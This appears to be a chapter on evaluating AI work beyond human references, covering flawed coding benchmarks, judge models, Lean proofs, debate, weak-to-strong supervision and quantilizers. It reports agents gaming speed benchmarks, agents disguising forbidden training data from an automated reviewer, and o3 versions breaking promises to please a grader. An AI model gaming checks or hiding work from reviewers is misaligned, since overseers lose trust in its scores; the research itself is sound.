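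### Tests written around one human solution

A test suite is a direct evaluator because it doesn't compare a program's text with a reference. But people write the tests, often for one particular solution, and that solution can influence what the tests check.

SWE-bench is a widely used coding benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging) that fixed it. An AI agent receives the issue and the old code, then writes its own fix. That fix must pass the tests that the human fix made pass, along with older tests that check whether it broke anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

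The screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention.

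One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the human developer created as part of the fix. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that gives its function another name fails before the tests run. The reference ceiling applies here too, because the tests depend on a detail of the human solution.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. If nobody could pass those without knowing the human fix, the highest score possible through skill alone would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

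Models could exceed that limit if they had memorized the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their human fixes from memory. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore partly measure how well a model has memorized the human fixes.

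OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have passed them because of weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated details or memory of the human fix.

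### Patches that pass the tests and still need work

Even sound tests cover only part of what a project's maintainers want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared passing tests with meeting maintainers' standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the percentages below are very rough.

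| Problem found by reviewers | Among the 4 patches that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function but little else. The researchers estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

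The second study used real maintainers and a larger sample. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

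The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage elsewhere in the code, and failure to fix the issue. METR told the maintainers not to require new tests, which probably made the agents' results look better. But the agents could not revise a patch after feedback, as a human developer can, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may differ for current agents.

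All the human patches pass the benchmark's tests, because those tests came with them, yet maintainers sent back almost a third. So a perfect test score doesn't show whether maintainers would still accept a human patch unchanged.

METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often tests reject good code are compatible, though they appear to disagree. METR's maintainers reviewed a few failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI found flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark.

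### Speed, where the human result is not a limit

An evaluator for speed optimization checks that the new program's output matches the original's and measures how much faster it runs. Using the original program as a reference does no harm, because the new program is supposed to produce the same results. It can still run faster than any version a human has written.

Three benchmarks score the same measurements differently. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, took 102 tasks from the histories of 10 codebases, each with an expert's optimization as the target. A patch succeeds if its output is correct and it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, used 498 tasks and scored each correct patch by

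speedup ratio = patch's speedup / expert's speedup,

where a speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, dropped the expert altogether. Their 32 tasks come from scientific applications and supercomputing contests, and a correct program earns

max(0, 1 − new running time / old running time).

Suppose the original program takes 10 seconds and an expert has reduced this to two.

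| Program | Time | Output | GSO | SWE-fficiency | Accelerate Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 s | correct | fail | 0.2 | 0 |
| Modest improvement | 5 s | correct | fail | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expert's version | 2 s | correct | pass | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Faster than the expert | 1 s | correct | pass | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fast but wrong | 0.5 s | wrong | fail | 0.2 | 0 |

GSO's main score gives no extra credit for beating the expert. SWE-fficiency's ratio doubles, because Ma and colleagues wanted a score that stays useful after models surpass experts. SWE-fficiency gives a wrong program the same score as an unchanged one, so the last row gets 0.2. The Accelerate Bench reward also keeps rising after a program beats the expert's time, but more slowly, because no program can save more than the original running time.

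Agents have improved quickly on these tasks. In 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks, and the best average ratio on SWE-fficiency was 0.225. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 10 public submissions on 450 tasks from the two benchmarks. On 85.3% of the tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the expert. This figure counts the best of the ten submissions for each task, so it overstates what any single agent can do, but it does show that the expert's time is no longer a distant target. Chen and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger targets.

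Accelerate Bench shows the advantage of a score that also distinguishes between correct programs. Of 512 programs from 16 agents, 472 were correct, so a pass rate would hardly have distinguished the agents. But the agents' scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks and scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on only 28 and scored 42.5%. The benchmark has no expert times, so these results don't show whether any agent did better than a person would have.

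Grading code by its running time is less objective than it sounds. Chen and colleagues re-ran the expert patches from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of GSO's 102 patches and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their benchmark's own standard of improvement every time. Only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 did, mainly because its median expert patch changed the running time by just 0.03%.

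The score also depends on how speedups are averaged. A patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower has a geometric mean speedup of 10. Its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/1,000 + 1/0.1), or about 0.2, which correctly reflects the slowdown. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for that reason. But it gives the worst results great weight. When SWE-fficiency applied it across tasks, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of a submission's total weight. Chen and colleagues compared eight submissions that appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards and found that 9 of the 28 pairs were ranked in different orders.

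### Attempts to beat the clock

Tests and timers can be exploited, as learned scores can. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, estimated that about 30% of attempts on the GSO benchmark used exploits such as removing features or tuning the code to the test inputs. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts used exploits and still passed.

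Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup removed most of the remaining exploits, because crude tricks rarely made the code fast enough. According to the full version of the post, 1% to 5% of attempts still got through, and adjusting for exploits moved o3 from second place on the leaderboard to sixth. The expert's result was a useful, demanding threshold here, but it will probably filter out fewer exploits as agents become more capable.

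Very large speedups need separate inspection. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) audited its most extreme cases and found that some were shortcuts specific to the evaluation. It also notes that the line is hard to draw, because tuning a program to a fixed workload can be good engineering if the program will only handle that workload. Fresh inputs help separate the two, since a genuine improvement should keep most of its benefit on new inputs of the same kind, while an exploit that depends on the old inputs should not. Accelerate Bench scores each program on private inputs for this reason, and some of its tasks generate new ones for every evaluation.

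### Judge models as a second reader of code

A judge model can read a patch and detect things that the tests don't check. GSO's judge, based on GPT-5, reads the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric, then classifies the agent's patch as a real improvement or an attempt to game the benchmark. The final verdict is the majority of several answers. Shetty and Jain tuned the judge by manually checking hundreds of the exploits it had reported. Those checks can reveal false alarms, but they provide little information about the exploits it missed.

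Other evidence suggests such judges are good at clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared a judge model, extra hidden tests and a detector for edited test files against human review. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and hidden tests added very little.

A judge and a specialised program can miss different exploits, so a team can reasonably run both. *PerfAgent* (2026) found that GSO's judge caught common exploits that SWE-fficiency's automatic detector missed. The detector was still useful because it recognised code that behaves differently when it is being timed.

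Judges can also review the tests. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used AI agents that could run the code and inspect the whole project, with a researcher making the final decision. This process labelled 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers labelled 34.1%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with its categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

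Shetty and Jain don't report results for their judge without the expert's patch, so it's unclear how much the patch contributes to a judge's accuracy. A judge given the patch might distrust an optimization that the expert didn't think of, just as a judge given a reference summary flagged true sentences that the reference lacked. It is safer to have the judge use the reference to name a specific fault, and then run the code to confirm it. Where running the code can't settle the matter, the team needs a human reviewer, perhaps helped by a second model's critique.

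### Proofs without a human proof to compare

Formal proof is the extreme case of this approach. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people to check. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its *kernel* is the small program that accepts or rejects them.

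On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody had a human proof to compare it with, and none was needed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

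1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. For the last check, two separate tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

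The first ground depends on people. Mathematicians had written the formal statement well before the proof existed, as part of a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and the AI that wrote the proof had no opportunity to choose an easier one.

Getting a statement right is harder than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

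for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, zero is a natural number, so a, b and c can all be zero. That gives 0 + 0 = 0, which makes the statement false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement required a to be both positive and equal to zero, no numbers would qualify, so it would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

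Some statements are long enough to hide such errors. Xena reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A valid proof may also establish less than the headline result. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematical papers in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

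Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked to. Developers responded by building additional independent checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

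A sound proof checker avoids both of the problems that affect other evaluators. It doesn't penalize a proof for being unlike human proofs, and it doesn't accept wrong proofs, however many a search produces. A team can therefore sample a million proofs and trust any that pass. But the checker gives no partial credit, so a policy in training learns nothing from the verdicts if every attempt fails.

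### What a check can cover

A program can check answers to a task if people can state precisely enough what they want, even if they don't know how to produce it. For instance, a sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input, and this can be checked without a human solution.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
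| A proof of a theorem | every step of the logic | whether the formal statement says what they mean |
| A faster program | the output and the running time | the workload, and how much numerical error to allow |
| A bug fix | behaviour on the tested inputs | which behaviour to test |
| Readable, maintainable code | formatting, typing and some measures of complexity | most of the judgment |

The last row is the hardest to automate. A program can easily detect formatting and typing errors, which METR found in most of the patches it reviewed, and a team can reject patches that contain them. It is harder to check whether another developer will understand the code in two years, because that depends on who the developer is and how the project changes. A proof can also be hard to understand, and the Lean and Mathlib communities still looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the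 17 million lines.

Optimizing what a program can measure may also worsen unmeasured qualities. Ma and colleagues observed that agents tended to make small edits suited to particular inputs, which were harder to maintain than the structural changes experts preferred. Such an edit can pass every test and run faster than the expert's version, but the maintainers may still have good reason to reject it.

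## Judging work that people cannot assess unaided

A proof checker could accept 17 million lines of mathematics that nobody had read, but most long and difficult work has no such checker. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Nor could anyone write a good reference to compare the code with.

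Work that people cannot check can be evaluated directly, using an evaluator trained on judgments they were able to make. Suppose doctors rate 1,000 answers to medical questions that they can check. One evaluator might learn to recognise correct answers, and another to recognise answers that would convince a doctor. Both give the same scores to all 1,000, because the doctors were convinced by all the correct answers and no others. On a question that no doctor can check, the first evaluator would give a persuasive mistake a low score, and the second would give it a high one. Researchers can't tell from these ratings which evaluator they have trained, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't help.

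Even if an evaluator agrees closely with people on work they can judge unaided, its reliability on work they can't is an extrapolation. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that automated feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. The proposed remedies either help people judge harder work or try to make better use of the judgments they can already make.

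### Testing supervision against a hidden answer key

Nobody can measure how well a remedy works on answers that nobody can check. Researchers instead use tasks that are too hard for some people but not for others, an approach that Cotra proposed in 2021 and that is now called "sandwiching":

1. Choose a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't.
2. Have the non-experts supervise a model on it, with whatever help the researchers want to test, but without consulting an expert.
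3. Have experts check the result, or compare it with a key they have written.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. Participants using this very simple method did substantially better than the model alone or people without it.

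The experts' answers are human examples, but they serve only as a hidden test. Neither the non-experts nor the model has access to them, and no training score rewards an output for resembling them, so they can't limit a policy's performance. They also can't confirm success beyond the expert level, so a method that passes may still fail on work that is too hard for the experts.

### Critiques

A rater may be able to confirm a flaw that they would not have found alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) applied this idea by training language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they also found the planted flaw about 50% more often. But the paper's measurements suggested that even large models can detect flaws that they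 don't describe in their critiques.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the method to code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them to create training data. On naturally occurring errors in model-written code, people preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. Their main contribution was thus to filter out false reports, which people can do only while they can check the model's claims.

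Later results are less encouraging about training a judge this way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods by hand. In one method, a stronger model learned to write critiques that would help a weaker one choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the four closed more than 23% of the performance gap between the weaker model and a stronger one trained on the correct labels. The models had only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might write more useful critiques.

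### Debates

A critique gives only one side, and a rater who can't check it can't tell whether it is fair. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using two-choice questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which must hold for debate to keep working as models improve.

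These judges, however, lacked information rather than ability. They could have understood the story if allowed to read it, and a well-chosen quotation was often enough to settle the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined this difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges who couldn't see the text again did better with debate than without help. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results were mixed. The second case is closer to the million lines of code, which people can read but can't fully follow.

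Debate did consistently better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games, including debate, if trusted models oversaw a system rated 400 points above them on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare skill. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, which is far from safe, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Success rates were lower still for stronger systems.

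### Learning more than the labels contain

The other remedy leaves the judgments as they are and relies on the model trained on them. A strong model may already represent whether a program follows its instructions, because it has learned to write programs. Imperfect labels might then be enough to draw out that knowledge, even where the labels are wrong.

Burns and colleagues tested this with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gives the *strong ceiling*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure, the performance gap recovered, as

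PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. When the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. In the example above, that would mean an accuracy of about 76%.

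The method worked least well on the task most relevant here, training a reward model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues remained far from recovering the full gap on that task. They also give two reasons why their setup may be too easy. First, their strong models had probably not learned in detail how a small model goes wrong, whereas a very capable model will have learned much about how people go wrong and may imitate those errors. Second, the strong models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, which made the ability relatively easy to draw out, but no such text exists for abilities beyond the human level.

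*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image task that the share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. If that holds for people supervising models, the method will work less well as models get stronger, unless something else improves. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that reproduces all of its teacher's labels gains nothing, so the paper advises against training too long on weak labels.

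Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents' best method reached 0.97 on the chatbot answers where the hand-tuned methods had reached 0.23, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

That number overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score on the test data each time, so they had many chances to fit their methods to that data. They also found ways to score well that had nothing to do with weak supervision, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another promising one failed on code. When the researchers adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training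 system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

### Automated research on measurable failures

The agents could work for days without a human judge because correct labels supplied the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the same approach to ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model, and three to five benchmarks measured the results. On each benchmark, the researchers computed

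share closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score),

which has the same form as the PGR. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

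The people were at a clear disadvantage because they could not test an idea and revise it. The automated figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't present the result as a direct contest. Still, the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which luck can't easily explain.

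The study also tested a kind of anchoring. In 30 runs, an agent started from a human idea and had to implement it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. Both groups did about equally well. The human ideas made little difference because progress was measured by benchmark results, not by closeness to the original idea.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled people supervising something more capable than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the two models were almost equally capable, so the result provides little evidence about supervision across large gaps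 in capability.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, they tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the automated reviewer would not detect it. A benchmark removes the need for a human to judge each method, but people still have to decide what it should measure and whether a high score came from cheating. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to optimize.

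### Choosing between research proposals

There is no benchmark of that kind for deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by asking them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

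| Confidence stated by the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Experts agreed clearly more often than the 50% expected from guessing only when they were confident and had discussed the proposals. Discussion alone didn't help. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

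The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of researchers' judgments about what is worth studying. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI had therefore not yet made models agree more with researchers on this question.

Even the 60% may be partly due to luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual range was 60% to about 41%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

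TASTE also has the weakness of any test that uses human answers as its standard. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. By the calculation used for GDPval's raters, 77% agreement would mean that the labels and the other researchers are each right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only 87%. A judge that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time, so noise in the labels would account for little of the model's shortfall.

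The labels deserve some doubt. Each researcher had 150 minutes, including the discussion, for a set of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The models also had identifiable faults that developers might be able to fix. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points.

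Results look very different when the question is fixed and an experiment supplies the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The score was how much computing a model needed to reach the best expert's result. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The score could show that the model had passed the human level because it was not capped there.

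The same contrast appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A team with a trustworthy measure of success can therefore reasonably let models run the search, but it has much less reason to let them decide what to search for. It also has no good way yet to train an evaluator for that decision, because the experts who would supply the labels often disagree.

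### Policies that learn to please the grader

The policy, like the evaluator, can learn something other than what its developers intended. It may learn to do whatever it predicts the evaluator will reward, instead of what the developers want. As long as the evaluator rewards what the developers want, a policy that learned either goal will behave the same way and get the same scores.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding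 task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. In a broader set of 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users or developers grew during training, while the balance between other pairs of authorities changed little. This suggests that training did not simply make the model more responsive to everyone's wishes. The size of the trend varied between tests, and safety training might reduce it.

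Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of these cases. In a separate set of tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Some models also recognised the test and gave the answer the examiners seemed to want.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy of this kind can score well on every evaluation it recognises and still fail where oversight is weak. This also affects the experiments with a hidden answer key. If a policy behaves well because it expects an expert to check its work, a good result doesn't show how it will behave when no expert can check it.

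### Limiting how far the policy can go

If nobody can be sure what the evaluator rewards on unfamiliar work, one response is to restrict how far the policy can move from human examples. Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). The method starts with a policy that writes roughly as people do, ranks its possible outputs by the evaluator's score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the original policy was to write each one. With q = 0.01, a team could approximate this by sampling 1,000 outputs from the original policy, keeping the ten with the highest scores, and choosing one at random.

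Write π₀(y) for the original probability of output y. The new probability is π₀(y)/q if y is in the top fraction and zero otherwise, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(y) is the harm that an output does, and is never negative, then

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) · expected harm before selection.

Suppose that one translated contract in 100,000 contains an error that costs the client $1 million. The expected harm is $10 per contract. Sampling from the 1% that the evaluator ranks highest can raise this to at most $1,000, and only if every contract with such an error is in that 1%. The limit holds however wrong the evaluator is, even if nobody knows what the error looks like.

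Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. An output can't be chosen unless it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability, so choosing the best of 100 also multiplies expected harm by at most 100. The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning gives much weaker protection, because it limits the average change and not the largest one. If training made a disastrous output ten million times as likely, raising its probability from one in a billion to one in 100, and left the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged, the KL distance would be only about 0.15.

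The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The original policy must already do little harm. A model trained to imitate people may produce rare, dangerous outputs that no person would write, and selection can multiply those too.
- An output must do the same harm whoever produces it and however often. A trading strategy that is harmless when one person uses it may not be when a million copies of a model do.
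- The limit applies to a single choice. If a policy makes T choices in sequence and the harm depends on all of them together, the factor can reach (1/q)ᵀ, which is a million for just three steps at q = 0.01.

A limit of 100 can also give little protection. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, one output in 100 was very bad but outscored everything else, so with q = 0.01 the top fraction would consist entirely of flawed outputs. The method protects against harms that are much rarer than q.

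This limit reduces performance. If quality is normally distributed and the evaluator measures it perfectly, outputs from the top 1% average about 2.67 standard deviations above the original policy's mean. Narrowing the choice to the top 0.01% raises that to about 3.96, but allows 100 times as much harm. A policy limited to the top 1% can write consistently at the level of a person's best work in 100 attempts, which is well above ordinary human performance. But the cap applies to exceptional outputs as well as disastrous ones. If the original policy would solve a famous open problem once in a billion attempts, sampling from the top 1% can raise that to at most once in ten million.

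## Testing an evaluator before trusting it on better outputs

Restricting how far a policy can move limits the damage a wrong evaluator can do, but a team still needs to know how wrong its evaluator is on outputs that beat the references. Ordinary agreement figures rarely show this. The five tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a team can drop a bad evaluator before paying for many ratings. They start from the record of a blind comparison on, say, 100 inputs.

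### Score the references as if they were outputs

If an evaluator reads no reference, we can compare its scores for the output, M(x, y), and the reference, M(x, r), on each input. We can then measure how often the higher score matches the raters' preference, separately for inputs where they preferred the output and inputs where they preferred the reference.

Suppose raters preferred the machine output to the human one on 60 of the 100 inputs. An evaluator that always scores machine text higher would agree with the raters 60% of the time, about what good metrics achieve on single translations. But it would be right on all 60 inputs where the machine won and on none of the 40 where it lost. An evaluator that favours human text would be right more often where the machine lost. A fair evaluator is right about equally often in both groups, although with groups this small, a gap of up to about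 20 percentage points may be chance. The test takes 200 evaluator calls and no new ratings.

Testing a reference-based evaluator requires a second human answer, r₂, because r would win almost automatically if scored against itself. The team scores y and r₂ against r, and asks raters to compare y with r₂. This means collecting an extra human answer and a verdict for every input.

### Measure agreement among the best systems only

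Suppose people and an evaluator both score ten translation systems from 0 to 100.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 80 | 74 | 66 | 57 | 47 | 35 |
| Evaluator's score | 84 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 79 | 75 | 67 | 58 | 45 | 37 |

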